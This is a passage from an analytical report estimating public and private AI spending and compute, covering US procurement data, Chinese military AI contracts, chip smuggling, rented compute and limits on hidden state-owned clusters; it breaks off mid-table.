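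The Index's own figure for the Defense Department in 2024 is about $600 million, or 74% of the $810 million in AI contracts and Other Transaction Agreements. The $90.7 billion figure is about 150 times as large, but it covers a longer period and includes money the department may never spend.

| Measure of US public spending | Amount | Private investment in 2025 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Potential value of new AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | $91.7 billion | 3 |
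| All AI awards, 2013–24 | $20.4 billion | 14 |
| All AI awards, 2024 | $5.9 billion | 49 |
| AI contracts and Other Transaction Agreements, 2024 | $0.81 billion | 353 |

Private investment exceeds public spending in every comparison, but the ratio ranges from three to 353, which makes it a poor measure of the balance between firms and the state. The 2024 total is the best of these figures for the narrower claim that investors put far more into AI companies than the US government openly spends on AI, because it covers a single year and counts money that agencies have committed.

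Stanford HAI puts the value of European governments' AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 at about $3.7 billion, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures leave out grants and often reflect the maximum value of long-term agreements, so adding them to the American total would combine possible spending with actual commitments.

### What the procurement database leaves out

The American contracts in the AI Index come from the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's public database of contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 4.6* (2026) tells agencies what to enter there. They must report unclassified contracts above a small minimum value, normally within three business days of the award. Two exemptions matter most for AI:

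- Agencies do not report a contract if the required data would be classified.
- They do not report one if other legal authority keeps it out, for example because publishing it would compromise national security.

The Defense Department makes most of the AI purchases in the database, and it also has many reasons to use these exemptions. Coverage is therefore likely to be worst where the government buys the most AI. Readers can't tell from a public total how much is missing, because the database gives no value for the contracts it omits.

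Some unclassified spending is missing too. The Federal Acquisition Regulation excludes grants and other transactions from its definition of a contract action, so it doesn't require agencies to report them. Stanford HAI nevertheless names the procurement database as its source for contracts, grants and other transactions. Either agencies report many grants and other transactions there for other reasons, or some of the Index's data came from another source. The database also omits subcontracts, so if a defense company bought access to an AI model and built it into a larger system, the database would normally show the defense company but not the model's developer.

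Even when the government reports a contract, the contracting officer may enter a generic code instead of the supplier's name if naming the company could endanger it or a mission. The contract would still count toward total spending, but the supplier could not be identified from it.

Secret awards would have to be very large to close the spending gap. Even if they had been ten times as large as the published awards in 2024, the total would have been about $64 billion, less than a quarter of private investment in 2025. But spending is a weak guide to capability, since a government can rent a model for a small fraction of the billions its developer spent on it.

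The database is more useful for identifying suppliers than for measuring the government's total AI capability. According to Stanford HAI, the government's top AI contractor from 2013 to 2024 by total value of contracts and Other Transaction Agreements was ECS, a Virginia company. ECS does not appear in debates about frontier models. Contractors that install and adapt technology probably did much of the work the government bought in these years, and tracing that technology to its developers would require the missing subcontracts.

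### Who supplies AI to the Chinese military

CSET's most detailed recent study of suppliers uses contract award notices from China. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how far the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, buys AI from outside the traditional defense industry. It analyzes 2,857 AI-related notices that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024.

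The researchers first searched for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "unmanned". They then classified each notice twice, once with a longer list of keywords and once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. If the two results disagreed, a person decided. GPT-4.1-mini also extracted the winners, bidders and prices, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Their broad definition of AI covers anything that may involve developing or using AI, including autonomous vehicles, specialized chips, virtual reality and data processing, but excludes medical systems. The longer keyword list includes "data", "analysis" and "server", so some of the contracts may be for fairly ordinary software or equipment.

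In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues studied the 338 that won at least two, after adding subsidiaries' contracts to those of their parent organizations. The number of state-owned companies in the table is calculated by subtraction. The number of contracts they won is estimated from the contracts' total value, their average value and the 21% share with no published price.

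| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 (72%) | 764 (48%) | $100.8 million (26%) |
| State-owned companies | 40 (12%) | About 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 (16%) | 423 (26%) | $43.4 million (11%) |

The first group's share therefore depends on whether one counts suppliers or money. It includes almost three-quarters of the suppliers but received only about a quarter of the money. State-owned companies' contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the first group. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won the most contracts, with 90. iFlytek Digital, the leading company without reported state ownership, won 20.

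These shares leave out the 1,222 organizations that won only one contract, because the researchers didn't classify them. Those organizations received about $148 million of the $535.5 million in published value. The share of the money that went to companies without state ownership would rise to 47% if all 1,222 were such companies, and fall to 19% if none were. State-owned companies would have at least 45% in either case.

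The label can also miss ties to the state, because the researchers relied on what companies reported about themselves. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker in the first group, received large investments from two regional governments, and its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute. McFaul and colleagues say many companies in this group almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so the group's 26% of the money is better read as an upper estimate for fully private companies among the repeat winners.

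#### What the notices leave out

The study contains no classified documents, and the researchers don't claim that their sample represents all of the PLA's AI purchases. The 2,090 published contracts with a price average about $256,000, enough to buy eight to ten H100 chips at 2024 prices, and together they cost less than the El Capitan supercomputer. Any large military computing projects are probably missing from the sample or divided among many contracts.

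Counting unpublished contracts would probably raise the state-owned companies' share of the money. China has traditionally bought major weapons systems from a few state-owned companies, often without competition, and such contracts are more likely to be secret. Private suppliers may also have more military business than the notices show, because winning a public contract can lead to others open only to invited companies.

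An award notice shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but not whether the supplier delivered a working system or whether soldiers use it. Awards have gone to iFlytek Digital for an AI speech translation system and to a state electronics institute for a $5.1 million data system. These notices are useful evidence of what the military wants, but they reveal little about whether it has anything close to a frontier model.

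In 2021 CSET also used contracts to conclude that the PLA was investing roughly as much in AI as the US military. The newer figures can't confirm this. The notices total an average of about $268 million a year, compared with about $600 million in US defense contracts and Other Transaction Agreements in 2024, but the two datasets define AI differently and leave out different secret purchases.

#### Shrinking access to Chinese sources

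Researchers outside China are losing access to Chinese documents. ETO says earlier versions of its corpus covered more Chinese journals, but CSET and many other organizations outside China can no longer get these sources. ETO's count of Chinese AI papers is therefore too low by an unknown amount. If the count falls between an older version of the data and a newer one, the cause could be lost access rather than less research.

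The loss could be worst for research close to the state. Scientists who want readers abroad often publish in English, but engineers at a state institute may write mainly for Chinese colleagues. If so, the remaining papers would make Chinese AI research look more international and less tied to the state than it is.

Gaps in the award notices also make trends harder to measure. McFaul and colleagues are missing a set of notices from January to April 2023, so comparing full years would have overstated the increase in AI contracts. They instead compare May to December of 2023 and 2024, when the number of contracts rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20% (the study says 16%). Researchers can keep using notices they have already saved, but they need new ones to see which suppliers the PLA has added since 2024.

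## How much Chinese capacity the sources miss

Losing access to Chinese documents affects chip counts less, because many of China's AI chips come from foreign companies that publish their revenue. Epoch AI's figures imply that buyers in China had 1.0 to 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The midpoint is 5.5% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's count excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

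### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a black market has grown in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e of Nvidia compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of China's official purchases from Nvidia since 2022, which is about 400,000 H100e.

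The study estimates the same flow twice: where chips leave the legal supply chain, and where dealers sell them in China.

For the export side, Epoch collected 12 alleged cases from indictments and press reports, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up 89% of that compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China, though it suggests that most went there. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. The US government confirmed in November 2026 that it was investigating Megaspeed, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed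 over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Epoch then guesses how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. It assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all smuggling (plausible range 10% to 80%), partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. Dividing the reported 282,000 H100e by a quarter would give 1.1 million. Epoch's median for this side of the estimate is 530,000 because it also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

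For the resale side, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by their sales:

smuggled chips = dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that dealers handle

Reporters' findings suggest that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch assumes that dealers handle 82% of the trade and that end users arrange the rest themselves. The dealer-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

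The published estimate averages random draws from the two results. This makes its range narrower than the evidence supports, because an extreme draw from one result is usually averaged with a moderate draw from the other. The combined range starts at 290,000, while the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. A more cautious range would be 180,000 to 2.3 million.

Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. In a working paper, CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined. These results only weakly confirm Epoch's estimate, because Epoch took its model of dealers from the same working paper. Epoch's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

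Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap were all smuggled servers, with the same price and mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e, or more than a quarter of Epoch's median, through a single country. Customs records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap is consistent with the smuggling estimate but doesn't prove it.

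### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent restricted chips in another country. Because the company doesn't own the chips and they never enter China, they don't appear as Chinese in the ownership data or on a map of sites. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data center capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

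King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is roughly everything that cloud companies could rent out after supplying the leading American labs, so it is a ceiling on supply and does not measure Chinese demand. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the actual total is probably close to it.

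ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts China's rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100e in November 2026. In its model, that is about a fifth of all the compute available to China and a third of what could train the most advanced models. The second share is larger because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented compute was more than a third of the total supply, but it has since changed its model, so the drop to a fifth is not evidence that renting declined.

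Satellite data support an amount of roughly this size. ChinaTalk counts about 0.7 million H100e added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam that probably have Chinese tenants. The count is weakest on who the tenants are, since satellite images do not identify them.

These figures may soon be out of date. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers if they give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems and does not yet cover data centers inside the United States. It also pushes data centers to identify their customers, so the US government could get the data that outside researchers lack.

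### Chips made in China

The count already includes Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least on paper.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's by this estimate, and at most 6%.

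The estimate starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. AI chips normally need HBM, and China makes little of it. Epoch works out how many Huawei chips each source of HBM could support, and the last column of the table multiplies those numbers by each chip's speed. Huawei's 950 series has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. The 910C has about 76%, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

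| Huawei chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM, some smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM, some smuggled | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

The total is within about 1% of Epoch's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also expects limited production. Its *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100e, so those exports would be more than three times what Epoch expects Huawei to make this year.

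The count could be wrong in either direction. Epoch puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips, the top of the range of outside estimates, so the known Chinese total may be too high. Huawei's chips also run further below their rated speed than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature.

Some Chinese companies design their own AI chips and have foreign factories make them, which is harder to track. Until November, a factory could certify for itself that such an order was allowed. ChinaTalk reports that the Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu since the Commerce Department ended self-certification. It does not estimate how many chips were shipped under the old rule. A count of AI chips can also miss ordinary processors that do AI work, though LineShine, the state-run supercomputer in Shenzhen, would add only about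 20,000 H100e.

### Sites and models without a public record

A list of sites misses an unannounced data center, but the chip totals may still include its compute, because the chips inside were usually part of someone's sales. The site lists are therefore weaker evidence about China. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's older list of clusters to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems.

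Epoch probably withholds the names and exact figures of the Chinese machines on that list to protect its sources. If a foreign database identified a particular machine, the owner or an official could take the underlying documents offline. An exact chip count alone would be enough for someone to find the machine by searching. But withholding these details also prevents outsiders from checking an entry or telling whether two entries describe the same site.

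Satellite images avoid this problem because nobody in China can withdraw them, so Epoch's newer database names its Chinese sites. The most closely studied is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks it building by building. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. To decide whether a building was in use, the researchers looked for water vapor above the towers, cars parked outside, and colored smears on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades move between exposures.

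By August 2026, three buildings at the site were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center. Xataka reports that the cooling equipment on four buildings could handle 286 megawatts. Epoch compared that figure with the capacity of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts), so the power estimate is fairly solid. The chip count is less certain because Epoch inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation.

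Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,175 at Colossus 2. A Chinese site can therefore look large from its buildings and electricity use but have modest compute.

Some of the largest Chinese sites are less well known. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another campus in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100e, 50% more than Horinger. The site is visible from space, but the report says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

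There is less evidence about models documented only in Chinese than about any other gap, and no good estimate of their number. Epoch's list of 95 notable models from 2025 includes 30 Chinese and 50 American ones. If the list had missed ten Chinese models, China's share would be 38% (40 of 105) instead of 32%. China would match the American total if the list had missed 20.

A shortage of chips does not rule out undocumented large models. At 40% of its 16-bit peak speed, Horinger could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in less than four days. Chinese labs, like other companies, need users and investors, which is a better reason to doubt that many such models exist.

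### The corrected Chinese share

Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them to a server maker or cloud company. In Epoch's main ownership figures they fall under "Other". Counting them as Chinese therefore raises China's share and leaves the total unchanged:

| Counted as Chinese-owned, end of 2025 | H100e (millions) | Share of 20 million |
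|---|---|---|
| Official purchases and Chinese-made chips | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| With smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.4 | 7% |
| With smuggled chips, median | 1.8 | 9% |
| With smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.7 | 14% |

With the AI Index's older world total of 17.1 million H100e, the range would be 8% to 16%. With the newer total and the more cautious smuggling range of 180,000 to 2.3 million, it is 6% to 17%.

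Epoch AI has also used customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips end up. It finds that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. The Chinese share is close to the corrected median, though the two figures cover different periods and smuggled goods may be mislabeled in customs records.

Rented compute should be counted separately because Chinese companies use it without owning it. Adding about one million H100e of rented compute brings the total available to China at the end of 2025 to 2.8 million, or 14% of the world total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gave a figure of 2.8 million in April 2026, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The two estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk used Epoch's data on official sales.

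ChinaTalk also tried to estimate the total from the work that the chips do. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, adds up chatbots, business software, surveillance, model training and other uses, and finds that they need about 558,000 H100e. It then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

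The two articles agree almost exactly, and their writers did not compare results beforehand. But the agreement depends on a guess about the share. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible; 10% would give 5.6 million and 30% would give 1.9 million.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including one million rented abroad, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, from the Russian news site ServerNews. The world total will be at least 43 million by the end of the year, counting the 20 million sold earlier and only Nvidia's shipments since. China would then have access to at most 11% of the total. The think tank's methods differ from ChinaTalk's, so the fall in China's share from 14% is uncertain, but these figures show no sign that China is catching up in compute.

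### Official Chinese figures

The Chinese government publishes targets for national computing capacity, which could in principle settle the question. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, cites a goal of 300 exaflops (3 × 10^20 operations per second) in 2025 for the program known as East Data, West Computing, which moves data processing to the country's west. The goal specifies 32-bit arithmetic, not the 8-bit arithmetic behind H100e, so the conversion depends on what the officials counted:

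| Reading of "300 exaflops" | Speed of one H100 (operations per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 67 × 10^12 | 4.5 million H100s |
| AI circuits using a shortened 32-bit format | 495 × 10^12 | 610,000 H100s |
| 8-bit arithmetic, ignoring the label | 1,979 × 10^12 | 150,000 H100s |

The highest result is 30 times the lowest. It is also two and a half times the corrected median for all the AI chips in Chinese hands, so it can't be a count of AI chips alone. The target covers all kinds of national capacity. In 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centers, 633 large data centers and 60 sites meant for AI, officially called "intelligent computing" centers. Many of the machines in ordinary data centers have no AI chips.

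Some reported figures are also targets rather than counts of installed chips. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. These would equal about 81,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now, but would take half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Quartz described plans to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in western China, at a time when the builders had no legal way to buy them.

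Export approvals cause the same confusion. US chipmakers have received permission to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times. If all of them arrived, they would more than triple China's official Nvidia purchases, measured in H100e. But Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China has effectively blocked imports of the H200, the main chip approved, and that many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

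### A large or a modest undercount

Some of the evidence for a large undercount comes from the models. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese labs show signs of Blackwell chip use. Chinese labs can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has built several large domestic clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwells. If investigators have found only a tenth of the smuggling, Epoch's upper estimate becomes plausible, and most of the compute in China at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

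H100e may also undervalue some of the chips that China bought legally. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H200's speed but unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk argues that the H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e.

Chinese companies' behavior suggests a smaller gap. According to Hindustan Times, Tencent's president told analysts that its model training would slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive warned that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Companies with large hidden reserves at home would have less to fear from losing rented chips. Industry insiders say the domestic clusters built from smuggled hardware are far from enough for training. Most of the alleged smuggling still comes from two cases that no court has decided.

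The median is a reasonable working figure because both kinds of evidence fit it. It implies that the usual count misses more than a third of Chinese-owned compute, but it does not bring China anywhere near the United States. The American companies that Epoch lists by name owned about 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025:

- 14 times China's official total
- nine times its total with the median for smuggled chips
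- about six times its total with the upper estimate

Adding rented compute to the median would also bring the ratio to between five and six.

### Who owns the missing chips

The undercount has much less effect on the comparison of firms with states. If smuggled chips are reassigned to customers in China, they come from owners Epoch does not list, so the named companies still hold 78% of the world's AI compute. That share would fall only if Epoch had wrongly credited diverted chips to the large American companies, or if China had many chips that no sales data include. One million H100e of these uncounted chips would lower the share to about 74%.

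The sources contain little information on how the missing chips are divided between Chinese companies and the Chinese state. The known renters of foreign compute are mostly companies, such as ByteDance. For smuggled chips, Epoch's study follows dealers and middlemen and rarely identifies the final user. In one exception, a broker arranged a $120 million order of servers with 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.

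The documented purchases by state-linked buyers are very small. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry. The published military contracts are also too small to account for hundreds of thousands of chips, but buyers of smuggled hardware have good reason to keep their purchases out of public notices.

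## How much classified state capacity could be hidden

Every government hides some of its computing from public records, so a secret program's absence from a public dataset is no evidence that it doesn't exist. Researchers can still use the datasets to put an upper limit on its size. If they know roughly how many AI chips companies have sold, and who owns most of them, states can't secretly own more than the chips that are unaccounted for.

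Secrecy affects each kind of source differently:

| Source | What secrecy hides | What may still show |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of models | The whole model | Nothing |
| Chip sales and owners | The owner's name | The chips, in the world total |
| Clusters and data centers | The users and the number of chips | The building, if it is large |
| TOP500 | The whole machine | Nothing |
| OECD.AI's cloud map | Cloud regions for classified work | The same companies' public regions |
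| Contract records | The contract | A company's own announcement |

Only the chip sales data include secret hardware in a total, so an upper limit has to start there.

### The upper limit from chip sales

The most generous estimate of hidden state capacity assumes that states own every chip whose owner Epoch AI can't identify. In the version of Epoch's data behind the AI Index, the world had 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 11.4 million came from Nvidia chips. Epoch can't assign roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute to a particular owner, which is about 2.8 million H100e, or 17% of the world total. Counting China's known 1.1 million H100e as state-owned too would raise the estimate to 23%.

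Epoch's newer figures are larger but give almost the same share. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use them to study how inspectors could find hidden AI hardware. Of 20.2 million H100e (they write "chips"), Epoch traced 15.7 million to named companies and 1.12 million to buyers in China, which leaves 3.36 million under "Other". The most that states could own is then

(3.36 + 1.12) ÷ 20.2 ≈ 22%

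All governments together could own at most 22%, and that figure already includes chips smuggled to China. The five hyperscalers own 71%, more than three times as much.

The calculation depends on two main assumptions. One is that the chipmakers Epoch tracks (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei) made nearly all the chips. The other is that Epoch has credited the right companies with them. The table relaxes these assumptions in turn, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

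| Assumption | States, at most (millions of H100e) | States' share | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States own all of "Other" | 3.4 | 17% | 71% |
| They also own everything in China | 4.5 | 22% | 71% |
| Untracked chips are 10% of the true total, and states own them all | 6.7 | 30% | 64% |
| Hyperscalers own 50% of Nvidia's compute, not 60%, and states own the difference | 8.0 | 36% | 58% |

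The third row overestimates what states could have, because the untracked chips include some that Meta and Microsoft designed for themselves. Even in the last row, states have less than two-thirds of what the hyperscalers have.

The true figure must be much lower, because some of "Other" has known owners. Tesla disclosed the equivalent of 120,000 H100s, and the El Capitan supercomputer accounts for about 44,000. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is another 660,000, though some of those may belong to the Chinese state.

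Neoclouds may own most of the remainder, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If "bigger" refers to computing capacity, those 15 own less than 850,000 H100e. Subtracting their capacity as well would leave about 1.7 million H100e for all the other neoclouds, businesses, laboratories and secret owners. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect further tracing to leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for.

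The limit applies to the end of 2025. The world's stock has more than doubled since then, so the same percentage would now allow a secret fleet more than twice as large.

### Factories, power and money

To match the hyperscalers with hidden chips, states would need another 9.9 million H100e from chipmakers that Epoch doesn't track, about half of what all the tracked companies have sold. A secret industry of that size is implausible. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

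The concentration of factories is much less useful for identifying their customers. A state could use a front company to order a custom chip design that Epoch doesn't track, but it would have to compete with Nvidia and Google for the same packaging and memory.

Power demand is a useful check on hidden capacity in smaller countries. Epoch's figure for the Abilene data center in March 2026 is about 860 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, all of "Other" would need 3.9 gigawatts for its computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at around 25% of power generation capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom, so 3.9 gigawatts would be about 3%, 7% and 12%. Britain could hardly hide a new load of that size, but the United States or China could more easily spread it across the grid.

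Cost is a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the chips. A government that secretly owned all of "Other" would have spent about $150 billion. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that the Manhattan Project, at its peak, took 0.4% of US economic output. The same share would be about $122 billion today. The Apollo-era space program peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Governments have spent on that scale before, so cost alone doesn't rule out a giant project. But a purchase of that size would take a large part of the chip industry's output, and chipmakers and their investors would notice.

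### How large a secret project could be

These checks weaken quickly as a project gets smaller. The table shows the computing power needed, the cost at Epoch's rates and the time for a training run the size of xAI's Grok 4 (246 million H100-hours), assuming the whole cluster works on it.

| Size (H100e) | Power (MW) | Cost | What shows from outside | Time for a run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
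| 1,000 | 1.2 | $44 million | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 28 years |
| 10,000 | 12 | $440 million | Cooling towers or large chillers | 2.8 years |
| 100,000 | 116 | $4.4 billion | A large site, normally with a substation | 3.4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,160 | $44 billion | One of the largest known data centers | 10 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. The chips for such a site fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with a tenth of the computing power has ordinary-looking cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

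The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all those below, but there were only four of them. Other work uses higher limits. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch's survey misses many below 100. At Epoch's rate, 100 megawatts would be about 86,000 H100e. A site of that size may be detectable but still undetected.

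Electricity records could help find hidden data centers, but only if the utility cooperates. A data center draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. A state could also hide chips in a factory that already has a large power supply.

All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they consider the upper end hard to conceal. They treat the million or so unaccounted-for chips as a rough ceiling for the largest hidden cluster.

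A state could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state with enough chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, each needing about six megawatts (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 chips. Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place, because the sites have to keep exchanging results. Running a finished model at separate sites is much easier.

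The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI compute China could divert before a hypothetical agreement with the United States to restrict AI. The estimate, quoted in a comment under the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a well-run effort begun a year before the agreement could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States clear evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for later detection. That number is high because the scenario is set years from now, when the world has about 200 million H100e. The same percentages of the stock at the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e.

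*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would have been about 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The post summarizes the same analysis, so it is not separate evidence.

Both figures also assume that the United States and China cooperate and can demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, which outside researchers can't do. An existing secret stock could be larger than these percentages suggest, up to the limit set by the sales data. Intelligence agencies may know of sites that researchers don't.

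A plausible ceiling for a single hidden cluster is therefore around 100,000 H100e. That is about 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so one such cluster would hardly affect the balance of compute between firms and states. But a state could use it to repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in less than four months.

### When the state uses a company's computers

The limit on ownership doesn't apply if a state uses chips that a company owns. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The project will add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction due to begin in 2026. *Amazon pledges up to $50 billion to expand AI, supercomputing* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Profit, calls the investment one of the largest cloud commitments aimed at the public sector.

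Only part of this capacity is for classified work. The plan covers three groups of data centers, called AWS Top Secret, AWS Secret and AWS GovCloud. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* explains that GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified work, and that all three are physically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud. Amazon's announcement doesn't break down the capacity by group.

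At Epoch's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 1.3 gigawatts of computing equipment would cost $49 billion, which fits Amazon's budget well. The power figure also allows a rough estimate of the compute. Known rates at large sites range from about 790 H100e per megawatt, at Amazon's campus in Indiana, to more than 1,200. At those rates, the project would have 1.0 to 1.6 million H100e if AI chips used all the power. Some of the power will go to conventional supercomputing, so the true number should be lower.

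Even one million H100e would be more than 20 times the capacity of El Capitan and about as much as buyers in China were known to own at the end of 2025. It would probably be the largest government-only AI capacity in any of these sources, yet none of them would list it as the government's. They would also treat a company's model on a classified network as private, or omit it:

| Source | Amazon's government data centers | A company's model on a classified network |
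|---|---|---|
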